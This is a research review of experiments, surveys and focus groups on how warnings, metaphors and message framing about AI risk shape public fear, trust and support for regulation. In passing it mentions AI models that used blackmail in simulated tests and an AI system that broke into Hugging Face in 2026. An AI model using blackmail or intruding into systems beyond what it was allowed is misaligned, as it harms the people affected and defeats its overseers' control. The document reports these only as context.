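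People who called AI a thief trusted it less than others did, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more. But people's choice among the 20 metaphors explained only 3% more of the variation in trust than age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and survey date already did. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the metaphors influenced people's trust or only expressed it, because each person chose a metaphor and rated their trust in the same sitting.

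## Whether warnings of catastrophe make people more afraid

Reading a warning about AI makes people rate its dangers higher, at least when asked within minutes. The evidence comes from randomised experiments, because polls can't establish cause and effect. The main experiments tested whole headlines, articles or packets of articles, in which a comparison to a bomb or a storm was at most one part.

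### Five headlines

In the largest test, Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about present harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

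Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read the existential headlines rated existential dangers 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. This is about the rise that would result if one reader in four raised their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs. Answers on such scales usually have a standard deviation of about a point, so *d* was probably between 0.2 and 0.3, roughly double the average for political metaphors.

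The evidence was weaker in the third experiment, which also used a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many is likely to produce some effects by chance.

These ratings measure people's beliefs about AI, which are not quite the same as their fear of it. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after the first experiment that their question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. They asked about the two separately in the third experiment, and participants still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

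### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings think the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about risk assessment, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right about ordinary readers, the existential headlines should have lowered people's ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured those ratings in several ways.

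| What people rated about present harms | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change after existential headlines | *p*, corrected for number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under .01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
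| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The only clearly significant change was an increase in fear. The only decrease, in the May experiment, just missed statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

The experiments didn't test why concern about present harms persisted. One likely reason is that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. A headline about AI escaping human control may also make someone trust AI less with hospital records or job applications. Another reason is that participants rated each danger separately, so they could give extinction a higher rating without lowering their rating for bias.

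Governments and newspapers do have to choose between distant and current dangers, because they have limited money, staff and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that talk of distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones. Readers of extinction headlines don't seem to become complacent about bias, but a parliament that passes only one AI bill might still devote it to extinction.

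### A whole article

In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, a sample of American adults matched to the census read a one-sentence definition of AI. Of these, 877 then read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, 829 read an article of similar length called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 1,330 read nothing more. The articles covered the same subjects from opposite sides. For example, the favourable one promised lessons tailored to each student, while the unfavourable one warned that students might no longer learn to write. The unfavourable article also warned of serious errors, unfeeling robots and surveillance, so it was mostly about everyday life rather than a takeover.

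Participants rated the future effect of AI on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The risk article lowered the average by 0.80 points compared with the control group, and the benefits article raised it by 0.40. Readers of the risk article also moved 0.67 points towards thinking that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The published text gives identical figures for support for developing AI, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The risk article also reduced trust in science in general by 0.22 points, while the benefits article had no detectable effect on it.

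These are large shifts for this kind of research. The one-sentence Pandora's box warning that Bingaman and colleagues used in 2020 mentioned the end of humanity but barely changed support for AI. The mock article may have had a larger effect because it was longer and gave people more reasons, and because the consequences it described are easier to picture than extinction. But the questions also followed the article closely. Someone who has just read that AI will damage education can repeat that claim when asked about AI and education on the next page.

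Another weakness of the comparison is that the groups differed in more than what they had read. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but the control group had no article, so some hasty participants remained in it. An attention check for everyone would have reduced this problem, and it is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.80.

Saying that the danger is close may not make people more afraid. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told three groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read the early date were not significantly more alarmed than people who read a distant one. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". If beliefs about an AI takeover are similarly stubborn, a tidal wave metaphor would add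 little fear by suggesting that the danger is imminent, though people may think about losing a job quite differently from how they think about extinction.

### Content and wording

Writers often describe AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that this misleads the public about what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this concern on Americans with no background in computer science. Between January and May 2026 they gave each participant one of five packets, each seven or eight pages long and made from three published texts. They discarded participants who failed a reading test, which left 815.

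Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, one packet used human-like wording and the other replaced it. For example, how models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version became "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", was about the dangers of AI. Its excerpts came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on models that used blackmail in simulated tests. One passage compared AI's future power with that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this packet to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

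Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The table shows the average changes on three of the 13 outcomes, each measured on a five-point scale.

| Packet | Readers | Agreement that humans may lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Favourable view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, other wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
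| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, other wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The wording made little difference to any of these outcomes. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. When they combined the two technologies, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data better for 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors of about 4 to 9. But for the Doomsday packet, the hypothesis of a change predicted the data much better for views of AI's effect on society (by a factor of about 147,000) and for confidence in safety testing (about 37).

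Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell in every group, including among people who had just read about catastrophe, because the statements changed. Before reading, participants saw fairly mild ones, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they saw stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI, and fewer people agree with strong statements, whatever they have been reading.

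The researchers compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, which gave an inconclusive result for loss of control. Comparing the groups with each other is more informative, because the questions changed in the same way for every group. Agreement fell by 0.14 among Doomsday readers and by about 0.35 among people who read the language model packets, so the Doomsday packet may have raised fear of losing control by about 0.2 points. This estimate is tentative, because only 97 people read the Doomsday packet and the researchers didn't report a test of that difference. The same comparison makes the packet's other two effects look larger, at around half a point each.

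Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is probably right, but the comparison was uneven. The Doomsday packet had a different subject, different evidence and a famous scientist's warning, whereas the test of style changed some phrases in neutral explanations. Rewording the Doomsday packet would have been a fairer test of style.

The statistical test was also better at ruling out large effects than small ones. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect, so the test would probably have missed an effect as small as that of the average political metaphor. Human-like wording is also different from a disaster metaphor. In the hurricane and flood studies, verbs that made a storm sound like an attacker did raise people's estimates of the damage.

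Wording had a modest effect in a German experiment reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026). In it, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Readers trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and more still when it described the chatbot as precise and objective. A second experiment, with 868 people, measured fear directly. Those who read about progress were less afraid than those who read about risk, and less fearful people judged a chatbot more favourably when they used it afterwards. Neither experiment included a neutral article, so it is unclear whether the risk article frightened people or the progress article reassured them.

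### One victim or many

Writers can also make a warning more vivid by describing what happens to one person. Tabi Ward tested this in an honours thesis, which *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about an AI danger such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

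Concern rose after both kinds of story, and it ended up 0.06 points higher among people who had read about a single victim. To find out why, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through something in between. They suspected that a single victim makes a story more vivid, and that a more vivid story makes people more concerned. The analysis first estimates how much more vivid people found the stories about one victim. It then estimates how much more concerned people were for each extra point of vividness, when they had read the same version. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the effect that passes through vividness, and the rest is called the direct effect:

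0.06 (total) = 0.04 (through vividness) + 0.02 (direct)

The researchers also asked whether a single victim made the danger seem more or less controllable, but that explained almost none of the effect.

A difference of 0.06 is very small. With 100 similar people in each group, it would arise if six of those who read about the victim answered one step higher than their counterparts who read the statistics, and the other 94 answered the same. The result was statistically significant (*p* = .016) because the study was large enough to detect a slight difference. A campaigner choosing between the two versions may as well use the one about the victim, but few readers are likely to react differently.

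The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that vividness fully explained the effect. They drew it because the direct effect of 0.02 was not significantly different from zero, but the standard error was 0.03, so the true direct effect could be zero or as large as the total effect of 0.06. Mediation analysis also assumes that vividness causes concern, which the experiment did not establish. The researchers assigned people to stories at random, but they couldn't control how vivid each person found a story. Someone whom the story alarmed for other reasons might rate it as more vivid afterwards.

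This technique is harder to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet, but the victim doesn't have to be real. The most compelling story was an invented one, set in the future, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. The researchers recommend vivid analogies for explaining a takeover, such as a "population" of billions of AIs, but they didn't test any. Comparisons to a tidal wave or the Terminator would presumably also work partly by being vivid. An effect of 0.04 gives little reason to expect much from vividness, though a mushroom cloud may make a warning far more vivid than one victim makes a story about deepfakes.

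### After the first warning

The experiments with headlines, articles, packets and stories all measured opinions soon after people finished reading, with no reported follow-up days or weeks later. Earlier work has the same gap. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven real news items about AI and extinction to groups of 50 Americans. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers called for studies of longer-term effects. They had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from asking the same questions twice. Asking people to judge how much their own views have changed gives even weaker evidence. In a pilot that *Effective AI Outreach* describes, 79% said they were more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, but nobody had measured their concern beforehand in a way that could confirm it.

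The best evidence on people who have already heard many warnings comes from an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

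| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | −4 |

This pattern could mean that warnings lose force with repetition, but it could also mean that people had already weighed the argument and had no reason to change their estimates when they heard it again. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

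Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the talk. If each warning had a lasting effect, those who had heard the most should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. This weakly suggests that the effect of a warning fades, but everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and the newcomers may have come because they were already unusually worried. The event also had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

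Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have nothing in their own lives to connect extinction to. Either could make someone agree with a warning and then put it out of mind, which is a reason to expect any fear it causes to fade.

People have also heard many more warnings since most of these experiments took place. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a post by Jacob Coxon warning of an AI apocalypse had passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Many people in the control group of a new experiment would already have seen such warnings, so one more would probably have a smaller measured effect, even if the warnings together had made the public much more afraid.

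### The claim or the image

Almost all the evidence here concerns claims about AI rather than metaphors. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines said that AI threatened humanity, and the mock article gave reasons to distrust it. The Doomsday packet contained a nuclear comparison, but only as a small part of several pages that also included Hinton's warning and test results, and no group read the packet without the comparison. No experiment has shown how much of the rise in concern would remain if people read the same claims without the frightening images. Most of it probably would, because claims and evidence have produced changes of a quarter of a point or more on short scales, while metaphors alone have had smaller average effects in studies of other topics.

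Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest the same thing. In July, Engagious tried to persuade conservative and liberal Americans to take catastrophic risks seriously by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

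This wasn't an experiment. The August participants were probably not the same people, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The August participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films, perhaps because the script had brought up Hollywood. But they had also just heard about a real incident that resembled those films, and Engagious credits the incident with changing their minds.

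## When fear becomes support for restrictions

A message can make people think much worse of AI without much increasing their support for regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a short text comparing AI's electricity use with that of whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, these readers rated AI's effect on the environment 29 points lower than people who had read nothing. Their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was only 5 points higher, on a scale of the same length.

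Electricity use is a very different issue from extinction, but there could be a similar gap between fear of an AI takeover and support for a law against it. Someone can be terrified of AI and still think that companies would ignore the law or that China would keep developing AI. The standard theory of fear appeals is an attempt to explain what frightened people do when they have such doubts.

### Threat and remedy

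Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. According to the theory, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems slight or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended remedy works and whether they could carry it out.

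*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) uses skin cancer as an example. People who feel at risk and trust sunscreen will wear it at the beach, which Witte calls controlling the danger. If they feel at risk but think it is too late for sunscreen, they control their fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate them.

The theory also predicts when extra fear starts to do harm:

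- If perceived efficacy is greater than perceived threat, people try to control the danger, and more fear leads to more action.
- If perceived threat is greater than perceived efficacy, people try to control their fear, and more fear leads to more denial or avoidance.

Witte calls the crossover the critical point. If people only half trust a remedy, a mild warning might work where a terrifying one would fail. But threat and efficacy have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the critical point before sending a message. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a supporter can explain any failed warning by saying efficacy must have been too low.

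A good remedy isn't enough to make people act either. In 1988 US officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but most people underestimated the danger and few of them did anything.

Health research supports some parts of the theory better than others. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which fear appeals had an average *d* of 0.29, and two others in which the belief that a remedy works predicted people's intentions better than fear did. Researchers broadly agree that it helps to tell people how to cope with a threat, but they agree much less about what happens when people react defensively. For example, Cho and colleagues studied cigarette warnings in four countries and found that people who reacted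 more strongly against the labels were slightly more likely to try to stop smoking, although the theory suggests they should have been less likely.

Moussaoui and colleagues tested three versions of a health course with 230 people, most of whom lived in Mexico. One version only described threats, and the other two added practical advice. They found no significant difference in people's intentions to change their habits, though the sample was too small to detect a slight one.

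The theory is also awkward to apply to laws. One person can't restrain an AI company the way they can put on sunscreen, so voters have to believe both that a law would work and that their support would make some difference. Witte counted angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, not danger, but a campaigner who wanted to close the reactor would call those protests action. Some reactions that count as failures in a health campaign could therefore lead to restrictions in politics.

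### What the theory predicts for a storm and a bomb

A storm metaphor describes a severe threat but suggests no remedy except shelter or escape, so the theory predicts that it would do little to increase support for a ban on superintelligence. Adding that the companies making the storm can stop would supply the missing remedy, although it fits the metaphor awkwardly because companies don't make storms.

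The predicted effect of a nuclear comparison depends on what listeners remember. Witte placed nuclear weapons fallout and reactor accidents among the hazards that people find most threatening and feel least able to do anything about. Mentioning nuclear war alone might therefore make people avoid thinking about the danger. Mentioning treaties and inspectors as well could have the opposite effect, because it would remind listeners of a remedy that governments have already tried.

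Witte gives an example from after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, when European governments reassured their citizens that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about accident prevention and the effects of radioactivity. If people feel the same way about AI, a speaker who compares it to nuclear war should immediately explain how inspectors would find a dangerous project.

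### A fearful article, a hopeful one and a mixture

A master's student at the University of Oxford compared fear with hope in an experiment with 1,200 American participants, but did not vary the imagery. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

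The fearful article raised participants' ratings of the existential risk from AI the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were the same size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. The mixed article raised ratings less, and the hopeful article raised them least.

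The survey also asked about two restrictions:

- A regulator. Should a federal agency regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines? All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant.
- A pause. Should developers stop certain AI work for six months? The fearful article did most to raise support. Feeling afraid made people more likely to want a pause, according to the student's analysis, and feeling hopeful made them less likely.

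The student's explanation for the first result fits Witte's theory. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support a regulator. But readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work and found their article more credible, which seems to have offset their weaker fear. A pause may appeal most to people who think no other remedy will be ready in time. Someone who has just read that safety efforts are going well has less reason to want a pause.

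The theory predicts that people respond with denial when a frightening message offers no remedy. Readers of the fearful article did not, but soon after finishing it they came to a survey question that suggested one, a regulator modelled on an agency that most Americans know. People who read a frightening post online and then go back to work see no such question.

The student asked readers to treat the results with some caution. This was the student's first study of the kind, with only a summer to complete it. It tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and choosing the statistical analysis had been difficult. It also used only one article for each emotional tone, so the results could reflect some other difference between the articles. The explanations involving fear, credibility and efficacy are less certain than the effects of the articles, because the student could assign articles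 at random but not feelings. Fear also doesn't lead to support for restrictions equally in everyone. The student noted that Republicans saw more risk in AI but were less supportive of regulating it.

Research on climate change also suggests that the most frightening message is not the best for every purpose. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports a test of 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages most increased people's willingness to share information on social media. Support for climate policy rose most among people who wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. Perhaps writing the letter made them see themselves as able to do something. The effects were generally small. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* adds that the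 gloomy messages lowered conservatives' support for climate policy more than liberals', but only by a negligible amount (*d* = 0.02).

### Eighteen messages

Campaigners have limited time and money, so they want to know which messages work best. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

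This method is a form of best-worst scoring. In its simplest version, each message gets a score between −1 and 1:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. The test produced plenty of data on each message:

1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18 = about 3,540 appearances per message

Each person saw the same message three or four times on average, so these are not 3,540 separate opinions. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a large gap between themes.

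| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with most appeal to Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality, mental health | Low |
| Existential risk | Lowest average |

Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most population groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the topic is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

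The test can't establish that, because best-worst scoring compares messages only with the others on the list, and one of them has to come last. If all 18 messages had doubled the number of people who write to Congress, the ranking could have been the same as if none had changed anyone's behaviour. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a control group and a record of what people did afterwards. They also relied on people to predict what would motivate them, which people are often bad at.

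The researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In Witte's terms, they already had a remedy in mind, retraining rather than a law. A message about jobs might therefore persuade more people to retrain than to call their senator.

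Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. Removing one mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, raises that theme's average to zero. Stronger messages about extinction might also have raised the average for that theme.

The researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or support such campaigns, including the Seismic Foundation, and they present the test as confirmation of a strategy they had already argued for. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, although campaigners also have a reason to find out which messages work, since they would waste money on ones that don't. Their strategy is to begin with harms that people already recognise. A law passed because of chatbots' effects on children could require safety testing and outside audits, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They concede that such a campaign might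 achieve only parental controls and warning labels.

### A real incident and a list of rules

In July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face. This was a real event rather than a comparison with Skynet or nuclear war. In Engagious's focus groups that summer, an account of the break-in did more to make catastrophe seem plausible than warnings from company leaders did.

But participants did not need to fear a catastrophe to support restrictions. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, they backed six proposals whether or not they worried about one:

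- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten its export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

People could support most of these measures for ordinary reasons. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd may still want a say over a nearby data centre, or want companies to admit when something has gone wrong. Even voters who favour a kill switch don't necessarily fear a takeover.

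Participants had doubts about whether the rules would work. Conservatives mistrusted bureaucracy, so they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. In August, some liberals suspected that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Explaining how inspections or penalties would work might answer these doubts, but describing AI in more frightening terms would not.

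Focus groups are too small to show how common a view is, but surveys also find broad support for specific rules. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 American adults considered arguments on both sides before giving their views. Arguments against regulating AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives, such as the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation, were convincing to between 59% and 69% of respondents. Even so, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. A treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency, had 74% support.

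A frightening comparison can't add much support for a rule that about four in five people already favor. It might do more to increase support for a drastic measure such as a pause, or to raise the priority of a familiar rule that people already support.

Fear may also work indirectly, by changing what people think of existing law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, found that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought current regulation was adequate. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned that there was too little regulation. Perhaps fear leads people to examine the rules more closely and find them inadequate. But the analysis is correlational, and people who already distrust their government might be more afraid of AI for that reason.

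### When politicians give the warning

People can support a rule in a survey at no cost to themselves. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, therefore also gave people the chance to sign a real petition. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. A control group read no statement, and everyone else read one of three by an invented politician:

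- Optimistic. AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote them.
- Pessimistic. They will destroy jobs, lower wages and enrich "tech tycoons", and the politician will protect workers.
- Balanced. Either could happen, and the politician will both promote the technology and protect workers.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which took the same three positions. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed these shares, after adjustment for characteristics such as age, education and occupation.

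| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (percentage points) | Willing to sign a petition (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 (not significant) |

Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had this effect, and the drop was statistically significant only in the United States when they analysed each country separately. The pessimistic statement, the one that resembles a warning, increased demand for government action but had no clear effect on people's willingness to sign anything themselves. It also didn't increase support for stricter rules on technology companies more than the other statements did.

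The experiment tells us little about what would happen if AI became a party issue, because the invented politician belonged to no party. A real Republican or Democrat who warned about AI might put off voters who dislike the party, regardless of what the warning was. The statements were also about jobs, which people may find easier to connect with government policy than extinction. Both statements used the metaphor of a "march of technology", which might trample on people's livelihoods in the pessimistic version and which nobody should stop in the optimistic one. Because the metaphor appeared in both, the experiment can't show whether it had any effect.

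Across the whole sample, almost 43% of people said they were willing to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed it on the website. Part of the gap may have arisen because the polling company made the researchers put the link at the end of the survey instead of next to the question. The gap is still a reason for caution about every other result on support for a regulator or a pause, since none of those studies checked whether people acted on their views.

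About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. People who had read different statements no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in which policies they preferred. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have made people forget a short statement about automation. But there is nearly always other news, and most laws take longer than two months to pass.

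## Who chooses the frightening comparisons, and who objects

Some groups that warn about AI do message testing before they campaign, which means surveying people to find which wording persuades them most. Two small groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, were doing this by 2023. In such tests, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats, according to *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites of articles by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

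The evidence for that difference is weak. The summary gives no sample sizes or figures, and Weiss-Blatt is a critic of both groups. The phrases also aren't metaphors, so the result isn't evidence of whether Republicans and Democrats react differently when AI is compared to a storm or a bomb.

*AI X-risk in the News* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 study, which showed seven whole news items to groups of 50 Americans. The study didn't test individual phrases or compare the parties. By the Observatory's scoring, 52% of those who saw the item from *The Economist* (26 people) became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30% (about 15 people) for each of two Fox News items.

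The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people better, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist* and only about 58% trusted Fox. But of two articles in *Time*, one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, while the other raised it by about 4. This suggests that content matters as well as the outlet, but 50 people per article is too small a sample to establish that.

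Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a much larger test in March 2026. Polls show that many people worry about AI, but few join campaigns. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab said it wanted to help campaigners close this "mobilization gap". It asked for $52,750 and promised to advise at least two large advocacy organisations on their messages.

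A technology entrepreneur reported the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores the harms relative to each other. If so, the score of 14 doesn't show that the extinction text had no effect. Extinction also came last in the 18-message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, where jobs came first.

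The Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which is a problem for anyone who chooses an image because it is frightening. People have nobody to be angry with over a tidal wave, but they can be angry with the owner of a data centre that raises their electricity bills. This may help explain why environmental harms did so well, but it is a guess.

### Andrew Ng's objection

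Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He makes this objection in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a March 2026 letter to readers. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by an unnamed "UK group" in which the extinction message largely failed, while messages about warfare and environmental harm did better. This is very probably Social Change Lab's trial, which matches his description in country, date and main result.

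Ng worries that public fear will hold back AI as it held back nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spent years stoking fear of nuclear energy, countries built fewer reactors, and millions of people died early from air pollution from other fuels. His comparison is also frightening, with over-regulation as the danger. He also expects a "flood" of new messages against AI.

His objection is strongest when a group campaigns on one danger because it fears another. If an organisation worries about extinction but talks only about water use, voters can't judge its real reasons. Engagious's focus groups in the summer of 2026 show how testing can change an argument. In July, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. For August, the firm replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It did so because of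 how people reacted, not because it had learned something new about AI's effects on the mind.

Advocates can reply that all campaigns test their messages. *Messages, frames and messengers* presents Climate Outreach, a British body that turns audience research into free advice on talking about climate change, as a model that AI safety lacks. People who want faster AI development study persuasion as well. *Persuasion with precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, advises organisations on winning public backing for AI in Britain. A poll by America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Under the heading "How to use this data", the group explained that the threat of China leading the world in AI can soften support for restrictions.

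This reply shows that Ng's complaint applies to his own side too, but a common practice can still mislead people. Whether it does depends on whether a group believes the claims it chooses to emphasize. A campaigner who thinks AI threatens both jobs and humanity can honestly mention jobs first, as long as they don't hide the other concern. The LessWrong post argues for roughly this approach. Its author publicly recommends that campaigners start with nearby harms and then give a fuller picture.

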